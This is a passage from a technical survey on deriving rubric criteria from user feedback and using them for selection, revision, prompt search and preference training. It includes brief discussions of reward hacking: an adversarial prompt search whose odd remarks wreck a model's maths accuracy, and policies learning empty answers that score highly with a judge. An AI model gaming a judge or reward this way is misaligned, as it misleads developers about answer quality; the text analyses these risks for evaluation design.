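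### When chance decides who reads what

Lin, Ben-Michael and Morency (2024), in *Optimizing Language Models for Human Preferences is a Causal Inference Problem*, make the same distinction for whole texts. (This Lin is not the one behind SPUR.) Their data are texts, each with a number for one reader's response. An obvious way to use such data is to train the generator to write texts that got high responses from the people who happened to read them. If generator f writes texts with distribution P^f, this maximises

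E[ E(Y | X) ], with X drawn from P^f,

where X is a text and Y is a reader's response. What they want to maximise is

V(f) = E[ g(X) ], with X drawn from P^f,

where g(x) is the average response if everyone in the population had read text x. The two differ when people choose what they read. People who use hate speech, for example, are more likely to read hateful posts and also more likely to rate them highly. A generator trained on their ratings could learn that readers in general like such posts.

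If chance decides who reads which text, E(Y | X) equals g(X), because nothing about the readers can influence which text they get. Many crowdsourced datasets meet this condition, since the platform assigns texts to annotators at random. But the annotators read the texts in the dataset, and the company wants to know about the texts its generator would write. *Causal preference optimisation* (CPO) bridges this gap by reweighting the responses:

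V̂(f) = (1/n) Σ [ P^f(Xᵢ) / P^R(Xᵢ) ] × Yᵢ,

where P^R is the probability with which the randomised study showed each text. Suppose a study shows each reader answer A or answer B with equal probability, and 60% are satisfied with A and 40% with B. If the generator writes A 80% of the time, A gets a weight of 1.6 and B a weight of 0.4. The estimate is 0.5 × 1.6 × 60% + 0.5 × 0.4 × 40% = 56%, exactly the satisfaction we would expect if random readers saw the generator's own answers. Training then changes f to raise this estimate. The method requires *overlap*, meaning that the study must have had some chance of showing any text the generator might write.

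Texts that were unlikely in the study but are likely from the generator get very large weights, which makes the estimate noisy. Doubly robust CPO (DR-CPO) tries to reduce the noise with an outcome model ĝ that predicts the response to any text. It adds up two terms:

V̂(f) = (1/n) Σ [ P^f(Xᵢ) / P^R(Xᵢ) ] × (Yᵢ − ĝ(Xᵢ)) + the average of ĝ over texts from f.

The first term corrects the outcome model's errors. If the outcome model has the two answers the wrong way round, predicting 40% for A and 60% for B, its average prediction for the generator's answers is 44%. The correction is 0.5 × 1.6 × 20 − 0.5 × 0.4 × 20 = 12 points, which brings the estimate back to 56%. In general, the estimate is right on average if either P^R or the outcome model is correct. Ordinary reinforcement learning with a reward model resembles using the second term alone, so nothing corrects the reward model's errors.

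Lin, Ben-Michael and Morency tried both methods on Llama 2 7B, a small language model from Meta. One dataset contained social media comments that annotators had marked as hate speech or not. In the other, people read a text about the Hong Kong protests of 2019–2020 and then rated from 0 to 100 how far the United States should support Hong Kong. GPT-4 compared the trained models' texts on 2,000 prompts per dataset. The table shows the percentage of comparisons that each method won, with 95% confidence intervals. Plain fine-tuning trains the model to imitate the dataset's texts without using the responses.

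| Comparison | Hate speech | Hong Kong |
|---|---|---|
| CPO against plain fine-tuning | 51.7 (49.5–53.9) | 52.8 (50.6–55.0) |
| CPO against the outcome model alone | 53.8 (51.6–56.0) | 54.2 (52.0–56.4) |
| DR-CPO against plain fine-tuning | 52.4 (50.2–54.6) | 47.7 (45.5–49.9) |
| DR-CPO against the outcome model alone | 56.0 (53.8–58.2) | 48.2 (46.0–50.4) |

The gains are small, perhaps partly because training changed only a tiny fraction of the model's parameters. On the Hong Kong data, DR-CPO did slightly worse than fine-tuning that ignored the responses. Lin, Ben-Michael and Morency suspect the outcome model was the cause, since it was a simple linear regression that had trouble predicting such noisy opinions. Poor predictions can make DR-CPO's estimates too noisy to help much, even if they are right on average.

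To simulate severe confounding, Lin, Ben-Michael and Morency also trained the outcome model on Hong Kong responses with the sign reversed. For the method that relies on the outcome model alone, the version trained on the true responses won 54.6% of 600 comparisons with the version trained on the reversed ones, so the confounding hurt performance. For DR-CPO, the version trained on the true responses won only 45.6%, so the reversed version did better. The theory implies that DR-CPO should withstand a bad outcome model, but not that it should benefit from one. They do not explain this result. I read it as a sign that the outcome model was doing little good even with the true responses.

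The experimental case for randomising is weaker than the mathematical one, and the choice of judge adds to the uncertainty. GPT-4 agreed with human annotators on the Hong Kong texts with a kappa of only 0.22. The annotators agreed with one another even less (0.17), so GPT-4 may be no worse a judge than another annotator, but none of them gives a stable measure of which text is more convincing. The proof also assumes that P^R is known, while the experiments used a language model's estimate because it worked better in practice.

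A company that randomises whole texts can learn which texts work, but not which of their properties matter. The Hong Kong data come closer to showing which properties matter, because a program built each text from two or three randomly chosen themes out of seven, such as bravery or mistreatment. We could estimate a theme's effect by comparing the texts that include it with those that don't. The router company could assemble test answers from interchangeable passages in the same way, although the answers might sound as artificial as the Hong Kong texts.

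### When existing preference data are enough

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar set out conditions under which a company with a large archive of past preferences can avoid running a new experiment. Each record consists of a prompt, two answers and the user's choice. The recorded choice must be the one that this user would make whenever they were given these texts. There must be no hidden confounder, meaning nothing unrecorded that influences both which texts people see and which they prefer. There must also be overlap, meaning that every combination of prompt and answers had some chance of occurring.

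Overlap can't be expected for whole texts, because nearly every answer is unique. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar therefore assume that the choice between texts depends only on a limited set of features, such as topic, correctness and length. Overlap then has to hold only for combinations of these features. If all these conditions hold, the preferences in the archive show what would happen if someone set the features deliberately. In the router example, the 80 short answers to hard problems provide the overlap. If the assistant had answered every hard problem at length, the archive would contain no information about how well short answers work for hard problems.

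Features that nearly always occur together cause problems even when overlap technically holds. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar showed this with UltraFeedback, a public dataset that scores answers for truthfulness and instruction-following. They labelled pairs of answers using their own reward, which gave truthfulness a weight of one quarter and instruction-following three quarters. They then trained reward models on subsets in which the two features were correlated to different degrees.

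| Correlation in the training data | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on similar data (%) | 69.3 | 68.3 | 67.8 | 67.6 |
| Accuracy when the correlation turns negative (%) | 64.5 | 62.0 | 59.7 | 57.8 |

The strongest correlation lowers accuracy by less than two points on held-out data that resembles the training data, but by almost seven when the correlation reverses. A company that tested only on similar data would hardly notice the problem. The two features have a correlation of 0.63 in the full UltraFeedback dataset, so this case is not unusual.

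Hidden confounders can do more damage. In another experiment, some simulated users cared about helpfulness and others about harmlessness, and a user's aim could affect which kind of prompt they gave. When the aim completely determined the kind of prompt, all three reward models that Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested scored below 55% on unfamiliar combinations of user and prompt, where guessing would score 50%. A model that kept the features of the text separate from the user's aims did better when the two groups' prompts overlapped somewhat, but no design could make up for a complete lack of overlap. The models also received a label for each user's aim, which a real company would seldom have.

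For a single criterion, we want to know how often people prefer an answer that meets it to an otherwise similar answer that doesn't. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar define this quantity as an average over all combinations of the other features. We can estimate it from archived data if their conditions hold, but they recommend collecting new pairs that differ in only one feature and asking people to explain their choices.

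### Changing one criterion and nothing else

The company can make such pairs by having a language model edit a real answer so that it no longer meets the criterion, or so that it now does. The company then shows both versions in random order to people with the same problem. To test "the assistant apologises", for example, the model deletes the apology. If people have no preference between the versions, the company can drop the criterion, even if it predicted complaints well.

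Most criteria are harder to separate from the rest of an answer than an apology is. If the editor removes a repeated diagnostic step, the answer gets shorter and may lose its only concrete instruction. Completing a partial answer usually makes it longer, and Kobalczyk and van der Schaar use completeness and brevity as an example of features that are hard to combine. The language model may also improve the grammar or make the tone warmer while it edits. If people prefer the new version because of one of these other changes, the company would wrongly credit the criterion.

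The company can have the judge score both versions on every criterion and discard the pairs that differ on more than one. This catches only differences in the listed criteria. The company can also make placebo edits, in which the language model rewrites about as much text but leaves the criterion unchanged. If people prefer those rewrites too, they are responding to the model's style. Sometimes two properties can't be separated, and then the test can measure only their joint effect.

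### Rubrics on Trial

*Rubrics on Trial* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) uses edited pairs to decide whether a new criterion belongs in a question's rubric. A language model proposes the criterion, and the method tests it with two pairs of synthetic answers.

For the first pair, a language model writes an answer that meets the new criterion and all the existing ones. It then edits the answer as little as possible to make it fail the new criterion while still meeting the others. A judge checks that each version meets or fails the criteria as intended, and another model, the comparator, decides which version is better.

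Comparing only this pair can make a useless criterion look necessary. Yang and colleagues give the example of a question that asks which of 21, 27 and 29 is prime, and a proposed criterion that the answer should check the options in at least two separate steps. An answer that meets it factors 21 and 27 and then shows that 29 is prime. To make this answer fail the criterion, the editor deletes the reasoning and leaves only the letter of the correct option. The comparator prefers the original, but the edit removed the whole justification along with the separate steps. A good answer could justify the choice in a single step, by noting that 29 is the only option not divisible by 3.

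For the second pair, the model therefore starts with the best answer it can write that *fails* the new criterion, then edits it to meet the criterion. In the example, the one-step answer becomes a two-step answer and gets no better, so the method rejects the criterion. A criterion enters the rubric only if, in both pairs, the comparator prefers the version that meets it.

Yang and colleagues tested the finished rubrics on nine sets of paired answers for which the better answer was already known. The table gives the average percentage of pairs that the rubrics ranked correctly, with half credit for ties.

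| Method | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Both pairs | 79.24 |
| Only the pair that starts from an answer failing the criterion | 77.25 |
| Only the pair that starts from an answer meeting the criterion | 76.11 |
| Comparing the texts of the rubrics, with no sample answers | 74.28 |
| Sample answers, but only one round of revision | 73.41 |
| Rubric written in one go | 71.07 |

Either pair alone does better than comparing the rubrics by their wording, and using both adds another two or three points. But on coding questions from one benchmark, each pair alone did slightly better than both together. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the comparator may misjudge answers it can't verify, such as complex code.

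Yang and colleagues tested how well a model can recognise a bad criterion by reading it. They added a plausible but harmful criterion to rubrics from three public benchmarks and asked a model which version was better. DeepSeek-V4-Flash identified the better rubric in 72%, 40% and 38% of cases when it compared the rubric texts, and in 84%, 91% and 73% when it compared answers written to satisfy each rubric. On one benchmark, a second model was right only 15% of the time when it read the rubrics, and 76% when it read the answers. People may be better than these models at spotting a harmful criterion, but the result is a reason not to approve criteria on their wording alone.

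Requiring both pairs to agree doesn't remove every side effect of editing. For the criterion "the answer includes an example", the editor deletes the example in the first pair and adds one in the second, so the version that meets the criterion is probably longer both times. A comparator that favours long answers would accept the criterion even if examples were useless. In the main experiments, DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote, edited and compared the answers, so any bias it has could affect every step.

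Yang and colleagues also prove that comparing sample answers puts rubrics in the same order as training on them would. The proof assumes that the trained policy meets every criterion and otherwise stays as close as possible to the original generator. Under this assumption, training on a criterion also adds whatever usually accompanies it in the generator's answers. For example, if answers that name the right router light also tend to contain the right diagnosis, training on that criterion would help users even if naming the light did nothing for them. Real training may not preserve this link, because the policy can learn to name the light without diagnosing the fault.

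Yang and colleagues trained three small models with GRPO to see whether better rubrics led to better answers. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 29.1% to 38.5%, compared with 35.7% for the best competing rubric method. For Qwen3-4B, the advantage over the best competitor was only 0.1 points (43.95% against 43.86%). GPT-4.1 graded these answers and the smaller GPT-4.1-mini supplied the rewards, so the judge was not fully independent of the reward model. No users took part, so the experiments show which criteria improve answers as judged by language models, which is only a proxy for reducing users' complaints.

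### Randomised exposure of real users

The strongest test is a randomised comparison among real users that changes one criterion at a time. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar call random allocation of prompts and answers across a representative population the gold standard. Neither their paper nor those on SPUR, CPO and Rubrics on Trial report a live randomised test of a single learned criterion.

One obstacle is the number of conversations required. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in dissatisfaction from 22.5% to 20.5% at the usual 5% significance level, the router company would need about 6,600 rated conversations in each group. If only one conversation in a hundred gets a rating, each group would need about 660,000 conversations. The company can't run such a test for every criterion on a long list, so it makes sense to screen the criteria with edited pairs first.

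The company can use symptoms of dissatisfaction as outcomes by counting how often users in each group repeat a question or give up, which gives it far more data than thumbs ratings alone. It has to check that the change doesn't alter these counts for reasons unrelated to dissatisfaction. For example, an assistant that asks "What have you tried so far?" will get more messages in which users restate their problem, and a classifier may mistake these for repeated requests.

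Random assignment removes confounding by the users, but the change being tested can still affect several properties of the conversation at once. For example, an instruction to ask which steps the user has already tried also adds a turn and may make the assistant seem more attentive. If complaints fall, the company knows that the instruction works, but not whether avoiding repeated steps is the reason. That may be enough to deploy this exact instruction, but not to use "repeats no step that the user has already tried" as a training reward, because the policy may learn to meet that criterion without asking anything. To separate the two explanations, the company could add a third group whose assistant asks an equally attentive question unrelated to earlier steps.

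A criterion can also have opposite effects on different requests, and these can cancel out in the average. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar note that the best degree of conciseness is higher for a summary than for creative writing. A test of "the answer is concise" on a mixture of both might find no effect, even though the criterion matters for each. If the mixture later shifts towards creative writing, a criterion that once helped could start to do harm. The company should therefore decide before the test which kinds of request to analyse separately, and recruit enough users for each. Even a clean result shows only that the change makes users more satisfied, which could be because it flatters them.

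## Scoring, selecting and revising outputs without retraining

Suppose the router company has finished testing and kept three criteria. A program that chooses between two drafts of an answer needs one number for each draft, so the company gives every criterion a weight, with a minus sign for a fault:

- +5: the draft answers the question.
- +2: the draft names a source, such as a page of the manual.
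- −3: the draft repeats an error that the user has already corrected.

A common way to turn these into a score between 0 and 1 is

S = (Σ wᵢcᵢ + N) / (P + N),

where wᵢ is the weight of criterion i and cᵢ is 1 if the draft meets it and 0 if not. P is the sum of the positive weights (here 7), and N is the sum of the negative weights without their minus signs (here 3).

Draft A gives the right fix and links to the manual, but calls the router an R200 after the user said it is an R300. It meets all three criteria, including the one that deducts points, and scores (5 + 2 − 3 + 3) / 10 = 0.70. Draft B gives only the right fix and scores (5 + 3) / 10 = 0.80, so the program sends draft B.

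Then someone at the company suggests a fourth criterion, "lists next steps", with a weight of +2. Only draft A meets it, so A's score becomes 9/12 = 0.75, while draft B's drops to 8/12 = 0.67. The program now sends draft A, although neither the drafts nor anyone's opinion of the first three criteria has changed. When two drafts are this close, their order depends on which criteria people thought of. Most rubrics contain more presence-based than absence-based criteria, which favours drafts like A that include more.

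### Choices behind the number

Small changes to the rubric move these two drafts a long way:

| Rubric | Draft A | Draft B |
|---|---|---|
| The three original criteria | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| With "lists next steps" (+2) | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| With "lists next steps" and "says what to do if the fix fails" (+2 each) | 0.79 | 0.57 |
| With "lists next steps", and −5 for the repeated error | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| With "lists next steps", and a cap of 0.50 on any draft that repeats the error | 0.50 | 0.67 |

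In the third row, the two new criteria describe nearly the same thing, so one paragraph raises draft A's score twice. This overlap is easy to overlook in a list of thirty criteria written by a language model.

The cap in the last row is a *veto*. It prevents a draft from making up for a fault with enough small merits, as it could in a plain sum. However, a veto also means that one mistake by the judge can rule out a good draft. It probably suits faults that are serious and easy to recognise, such as telling a customer to open the power supply.

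The weights also imply trade-offs between criteria that nobody may have intended. Under the original rubric, a draft that names a source but doesn't answer the question scores 0.50, the same as a draft that answers the question but repeats the error. An empty reply scores 0.30 because it repeats no error. The company could divide by the positive weights alone, which would give the empty reply 0 and drafts A and B 0.57 and 0.71. This can't reorder drafts for the same request, but if each request has its own rubric, it can change which of two assistants has the higher average over many requests.

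Most developers set the weights by hand. In HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations, each criterion carries positive points for something the answer must contain or negative points for something it must avoid (*On Predicting the Post-training Potential of Pre-trained LLMs*, 2026). *GAPS* (2025), which presents a rival medical benchmark, objects that HealthBench gives no transparent reason for ranking one element above another. The objection applies to most rubrics, including the router company's.

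The judge can also grade a criterion instead of answering yes or no. Chen and colleagues call yes/no criteria atomic and graded ones analytic. Suppose the question had three parts and draft B covered two of them. A yes/no judge would score the draft 0.80 if it passed the criterion and 0.30 if it failed. A graded check would award two thirds of the five points, for a score of 0.63, which is below draft A's 0.70 even under the original rubric. Grading loses less information, but how far a draft answers the question is harder to judge consistently than whether it names a source.

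Finally, instead of calculating scores, the company could show the judge both drafts and the whole rubric and ask which draft is better. The judge can then consider how the criteria interact, for instance by ignoring a source that supports the wrong fix. But nobody can recompute the verdict by hand or see how much each criterion counted. The same choice arises when a rubric supplies a training reward.

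### Learning the weights from preferences

A *concept-bottleneck reward model* learns the weights from data. Laguna, Kobalczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks*, built one with ten concepts, among them correctness, verbosity, safety and readability. One part of the model reads the prompt x and an answer y and gives a score for each concept, c(x, y). Another part reads only the prompt and gives a weight for each concept, w(x). The reward is

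r(x, y) = Σ wₖ(x) × cₖ(x, y),

and the probability that people prefer y to another answer y′ is σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The name "bottleneck" refers to the fact that an answer can affect the reward only through its ten scores.

Because the weights depend on the prompt, the model can favour short summaries and long tutorials. In an invented example, answer y scores 0.8 for correctness and 0.9 for verbosity, and answer y′ scores 0.7 and 0.3. If the prompt asks for a summary and the weights are 2 for correctness and −1 for verbosity, the rewards are 0.7 for y and 1.1 for y′, so the model gives y a 40% chance of being preferred. If the prompt asks for a tutorial and the verbosity weight is +0.5 instead, the rewards are 2.05 and 1.55, and the chance rises to 62%.

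Training needs labels for each concept (which of two answers is more correct, which is more readable) as well as overall preferences. These labels are expensive to collect, so Laguna and colleagues requested those expected to reduce the model's uncertainty most. This made the model's concept scores accurate faster than requesting labels at random, but did not make it better at predicting preferences. GPT-4o supplied the concept labels, so the experiment shows that the model can learn to reproduce GPT-4o's judgements of honesty or coherence, which may not match a user's.

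Like other estimates from past choices, learned weights are unreliable for features that usually occur together. Laguna and colleagues also used UltraFeedback, where truthfulness and instruction-following are correlated. A developer might conclude from a small weight on truthfulness that users don't care about it, when the model has attributed its effect to instruction-following.

### How far best-of-n can move the answers

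Best-of-n leaves the generator as it is, but users see a different mix of answers. We can measure the change with the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the selected answers and the generator's ordinary ones. Researchers had long used the formula

log n − (n − 1)/n

as its exact value. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that it is only an upper bound. It comes to 1.20 for 8 drafts and 3.17 for 64, so eight times the compute adds about 2.

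The bound is loose when the generator has few possible answers. If it outputs only yes or no, with equal probability, and the judge scores yes higher, then best-of-8 nearly always gives yes. The true divergence is 0.67, and never exceeds log 2, or 0.69, however many drafts the company draws. The bound is nearly exact for long answers, because the generator rarely writes the same text twice. Beirami and colleagues show that the error is at most 2n(n − 1)δ, where δ is the probability of the most likely answer. With 8 drafts and a δ of one in a million, this limit is about 0.0001.

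They also show that the selected draft beats a fresh draft at most n/(n + 1) of the time, or 89% for n = 8. The fresh draft and the eight candidates are nine draws from the same generator, so if no two tie, the fresh one is the best with probability 1/9. Ties lower the win rate, and they are common with a rubric, since three yes/no criteria allow at most eight different scores. "Beats" here means a higher score from the judge that did the selecting, so a worthless judge would achieve the same 89% as a good one.

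The formula for best-of-n also implies that selection can make an answer at most n times as likely as it is in a single draft. If the generator gives the pointless advice to move the router to another shelf in 1% of its drafts, and the judge always scores those drafts highest, 7.7% of the answers that users see under best-of-8 will contain it. With 64 drafts, 47% will. So best-of-n makes the judge's mistakes more frequent, but the company can calculate and limit the increase.

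### Revising drafts against learned criteria

If all eight drafts call the router an R200, the company needs to revise a draft instead of just selecting one. *RubricsTree* (2026) describes a revision procedure for health questions. A model first picks the criteria relevant to the question, because checking an answer against a whole catalogue is slow and adds noise. It then scores the answer on those criteria and uses the results to rewrite it.

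In *Feedback-to-Rubrics* (2026), Yoshida, Kuroki and colleagues at Sakana AI measured how much learned criteria add to revision. Their method starts from comments that reviewers attach to particular passages, such as "this claim needs a citation". A language model reads the comments in the training set and writes a first rubric. A second model uses the rubric to predict what the reviewer said about a passage, and lists the criteria it used. A judge scores the prediction from 0 to 10 against the real comment. Another model then rewrites the rubric, using each prediction together with its score and criteria to trace mistakes to particular criteria. After ten rounds, the method keeps the rubric that did best on validation data.

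Averaged over nine tasks, predictions scored 2.90 without a rubric, 4.66 with the first rubric and 4.93 with the refined one, so most of the improvement came from having a rubric at all. The improvement also came mainly from six tasks in which a language model had written both the texts and the comments from a reference rubric, which makes a rubric easier to recover. On those tasks, the average rose from 1.41 to 4.15. On the two tasks with comments from real reviewers, scores rose by 0.42 for research proposals, which is within the variation between runs, and by 0.73 for student essays.

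For the revision test, Yoshida and colleagues had a language model write deliberately poor texts for those six tasks and then revise each one three times. They counted how many more items of the reference rubric the revised texts met. The table compares this with comment prediction.

| Field | Comment score, no rubric | Comment score, refined rubric | Items gained, no rubric | Items gained, refined rubric |
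|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 0.56 | 2.75 | 3.87 | 4.95 |
| Chemistry | 1.76 | 3.73 | 2.92 | 4.73 |
| Cybersecurity | 1.18 | 7.43 | 1.98 | 2.08 |
| Education | 1.37 | 3.95 | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| Health | 1.82 | 4.75 | 6.29 | 8.07 |
| Materials | 1.79 | 2.31 | 4.53 | 5.17 |

On average, revision added 3.41 items without a rubric, 4.03 with the first rubric and 4.30 with the refined one. Revision without a rubric therefore achieved about four fifths of the improvement seen with the refined rubric, which is unsurprising when the first draft is deliberately bad. Developers who report gains from revision with a rubric should always report the gain without one too.

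I find the cybersecurity row most informative. The rubric improved prediction of comments far more there than in any other field, yet it barely helped revision. In materials science, it barely improved prediction but helped revision somewhat. With only six fields, this mismatch could be due to chance. The test also counts only items on the reference rubric, so it would not detect that a revision had become tedious to read while meeting more items.

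### Searching for a better prompt with written criticism

If outputs keep failing the same criterion, the company would do better to change the prompt. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) automates this with a search that uses written criticism as well as scores.

GEPA keeps a pool of prompts. In each round it takes one, runs the system with it on a few training tasks, and collects a score and a written explanation for each task, such as an error message or a list of failed criteria. In the router case, the explanation might be that the answer proposed a restart after the user had mentioned restarting twice. A language model reads the prompt, the answers and the explanations, and writes a new prompt. If the new prompt scores higher than the old one on the same tasks, GEPA scores it on a larger validation set and adds it to the pool.

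GEPA keeps every prompt that scores best on at least one validation task, and chooses which one to develop next with probability proportional to the number of tasks it leads. Suppose prompt P scores 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2 on three tasks, and prompt Q scores 0.5, 0.5 and 0.8. A greedy search would develop only P, which has the better average, while GEPA would choose Q a third of the time. On four benchmarks, GEPA's rule gained 12.4 points over the starting prompt, compared with 6.1 for always developing the prompt with the best average.

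Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with GRPO and with MIPROv2, an earlier program that chooses instructions and worked examples for a prompt. The table gives test scores for Qwen3 8B, a small open model. HotpotQA and HoVer require searching several documents, and IFBench tests how well a model follows precise instructions. PUPA tests whether a system can use an outside model without revealing private information. The last two benchmarks in the table test mathematics.

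| Method | HotpotQA | HoVer | IFBench | PUPA | AIME-2025 | LiveBench-Math | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting prompt | 42.3 | 35.3 | 36.9 | 80.8 | 27.3 | 48.7 | 45.2 |
| GRPO | 43.3 | 38.7 | 35.9 | 86.7 | 38.0 | 51.3 | 48.9 |
| MIPROv2 | 55.3 | 47.3 | 36.2 | 81.6 | 20.0 | 46.6 | 47.8 |
| GEPA | 62.3 | 52.3 | 38.6 | 91.9 | 32.0 | 52.0 | 54.9 |

GEPA used about 3,900 trial runs per task on average, while GRPO used 24,000. However, nearly all of GEPA's lead over GRPO comes from the two search tasks. The starting prompt for the second search in HotpotQA was a one-line instruction to produce a query. GEPA's version specifies that the query should look for what the first search missed. A model plausibly learns this faster from a sentence than from thousands of scores. On the AIME competition problems, where no sentence supplies the missing skill, GRPO scored six points higher.

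Later tests are less favourable. Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps*, ran GEPA on two newer models that reason before answering, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B. On 250 mathematics problems, it raised DeepSeek's accuracy from 85.2% to 90.8% and Qwen's from 82.8% to 90.4%. Much of DeepSeek's gain seems to have come from putting the final answer in a form the scoring program could read, rather than from better mathematics. On HotpotQA, GEPA helped neither model, and for Qwen it kept the starting prompt. This version of HotpotQA supplies the documents, so there was no search strategy to learn.

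GEPA did not improve on a carefully hand-written prompt. *Reinforced Agent* (2026) did improve on hand-written prompts for a model that reviews another model's use of software tools, but by only 1.5 and 2.8 points on two sets of tests, and the prompt became four and a half times as long.

Prompt search can also mistake luck for progress. If a program tries k prompts on m validation tasks and keeps the best, we should expect an apparent gain of roughly

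(s / √m) × √(2 ln k)

even if none of the prompts is any better than the first. Here s is the standard deviation, across tasks, of the difference between a new prompt's score and the old one's. For DeepSeek on HotpotQA, with nine prompts, 100 tasks and an s of 0.181, this comes to 3.8 points. GEPA's validation gain was 1.3 points, and on new questions the prompt did 0.8 points worse, a difference that could itself be chance. Giummarra and colleagues warn that the formula is only a rough guide. A related method, SkillOpt, raised Qwen's validation score on HotpotQA by 15.6 points and then lost 3.2 on new questions.

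A larger validation set could help, but it would require more trial runs, and GEPA already uses most of its runs for validation. *Explore More, Validate Less* (2026) tests variants of GEPA that fully validate 20 prompts instead of 30 and put more effort into proposing new ones. At least one variant outperformed GEPA in seven of ten combinations of model and dataset.

Some prompts fail on new tasks because they contain notes on the old ones. In *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026), GEPA revised the instructions for a model that carries out tasks on a computer's command line. The prompt grew from 5 lines to 103 and then 195, mostly lessons listed under the names of individual tasks, and it made performance on new tasks worse. This problem is easy to detect, because anyone can read the prompt and look for lines that apply to only one case.

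Agrawal and colleagues also reversed the search's objective, rewarding prompts that made GPT-5 Mini fail while keeping the task intact. The winning prompt added a few true but unrelated remarks about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins. Accuracy on the AIME problems fell from 76% to 10%, largely because the model copied the answer placeholder instead of filling it in. A search that maximises a judge's score can presumably find equally odd wording that raises the score.

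### Generated criteria for images

The criteria so far have concerned text, but people also find it hard to say why they prefer one picture to another. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) gives a prompt and two pictures to a model that can read images, tells it which picture people preferred, and asks for criteria that explain the choice. The model writes five candidate rubrics per pair. A second call checks whether each rubric leads to the known choice, and those that fail go back for rewriting. A language model then merges the rubrics that pass into one for the whole task, and about 100 pairs are enough to produce it. As with SPUR, the model writes its reasons after seeing the outcome. The check also uses the same pair, so although 87% of rubrics pass at the first attempt, passing is weak evidence that a criterion holds for other pictures.

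The judge then reads the merged rubric and gives one overall verdict on each new pair. Without training, this raised agreement with people's choices by 1.7 to 6.3 points across three judges and four sets of pairs. Agreement also rose with more candidate rubrics per pair, from 69.8% with one to 74.4% with twenty for the smallest judge on one of the sets.

The judges' sensitivity to the order of the pictures was a worse problem than missing criteria. On the same set, the smallest judge agreed with people on 84.5% of pairs in their original order but on only 49.9% when the two pictures were swapped. The generated rubric raised agreement in the swapped order only to 54.4%. Adding examples of human choices with reasons raised it to 79.8%. Anyone who selects outputs by pairwise verdicts should therefore get each verdict in both orders, which takes 14 calls to the judge instead of 7 to find the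 best of eight pictures by knockout.

The main image-generation results in *Auto-Rubric as Reward* did require training. The paper used the verdicts to train a small set of parameters added to FLUX.1-dev, an open image generator. On GenEval, which uses an object detector to check whether a picture contains what the prompt asked for, the score rose from 0.66 to 0.74 with the smallest judge and to 0.80 with the best one. Gains on image editing were small (from 7.54 to 7.85 out of 10 on one benchmark). These figures compare the trained generator with the untrained one, so they include any gain the same training would have produced with a judge that had no rubric.

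### Trying out a target before training on it

The router company can use best-of-n to test its rubric before training on it. It can take a few hundred old questions, draw 16 drafts for each and have the judge check every draft against every criterion. GRPO would learn almost nothing from a criterion that all 16 drafts usually meet or all usually fail. The company can then have a reference judge or paid readers rate the judge's highest-scoring draft from the first 2, 4, 8 and 16. If the judge's scores rise with the number of drafts while the other ratings stay level, the rubric has stopped tracking quality after only a small amount of optimisation, and training on it would almost certainly waste money.

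Selection also lets the company run the randomised test it needs most. Half of its users get the draft the judge scored highest, and the other half get a randomly chosen draft. If the first group doesn't complain less than the second, raising the score doesn't help users, at least among the drafts the generator already writes. The company can stop the test the same afternoon because it has no model to restore.

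Revision and prompt search test whether the generator can meet a criterion when told what it is. If one line in the prompt stops the assistant from proposing repeated restarts, the company may not need to train it. If the assistant still gets the router's model wrong when given the criterion, it may lack access to the customer's records, a problem that training on a reward can't fix.

But a successful rehearsal doesn't guarantee successful training. *P²O* (2026) used GEPA to find prompts that helped a model solve hard mathematics problems, then trained the model to do as well without them. Prompts written by a stronger model scored higher in the search, averaging 24.4% against 16.2% for prompts the model wrote itself, but only a fraction of the gain remained after training. *P²O* attributes this to the prompts drawing out reasoning too far from what the model could produce unaided. The rehearsal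 can also miss bad behaviour. If the generator writes a certain kind of empty but high-scoring answer once in 100,000 drafts, the company won't see it among a few thousand, but a long training run may find and reinforce it.

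## Training the generator on the criteria

If the router company's rubric passes its best-of-n test, the company can then train the assistant. It can turn old complaints into pairs of better and worse answers for DPO, or use the rubric's score as the reward in GRPO. In *WildFeedback*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024) adapted SPUR's criteria to detect dissatisfaction, then used real complaints and answer pairs to retrain a generator.

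### From a complaint to a training pair

Shi and colleagues started from 148,715 WildChat conversations with more than one turn. GPT-4o checked every user message against nine dissatisfaction criteria. A message meets one of them if the user

- expresses annoyance or anger,
- asks for a revision or repeats a question,
- points out a factual error,
- expects something the assistant can't do,
- doesn't respond to the assistant's questions,
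- implies that the assistant ignored the request,
- finds the service worse than before or elsewhere,
- wants more detail, or
- wants a different style.

GPT-4o flagged 27,711 messages in 13,582 conversations.

All nine criteria describe the user, and Shi and colleagues use them only to find answers that went wrong. GPT-4o then reads the conversation and summarises what the user wanted, such as concise and direct answers. In the router case, "I told you, I've restarted it twice" would flag the previous answer, and the summary might be "the user wants a step they haven't tried yet". The optimisation target is therefore what the user wanted from the answer in that conversation, not one of the nine criteria.

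The prompt for each training pair is the conversation up to the assistant's bad answer, which becomes the rejected answer. GPT-4o writes the preferred answer with the user's wishes in its instructions. It is also told to keep the response safe, because some users wanted harmful content. The generator doesn't see the wishes during training, so it has to learn to anticipate them. This method produced 20,281 pairs. In a second version of the data, the model to be trained writes both answers, one with the wishes in its instructions and one without.

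Shi and colleagues checked 500 samples by asking GPT-4o which answer in each pair was better. When GPT-4o couldn't see the wishes, it often chose the answer that ignored them. With the wishes as a checklist, it chose the intended answer in over 70% of the pairs GPT-4o had written, but in only about half of those the smaller models had written. Shi and colleagues discarded the smaller models' pairs that failed this check, leaving 9,194 to 11,509 pairs per model. They kept all of GPT-4o's pairs, so by the same check, up to 30% of those may be useless or misleading as training data.

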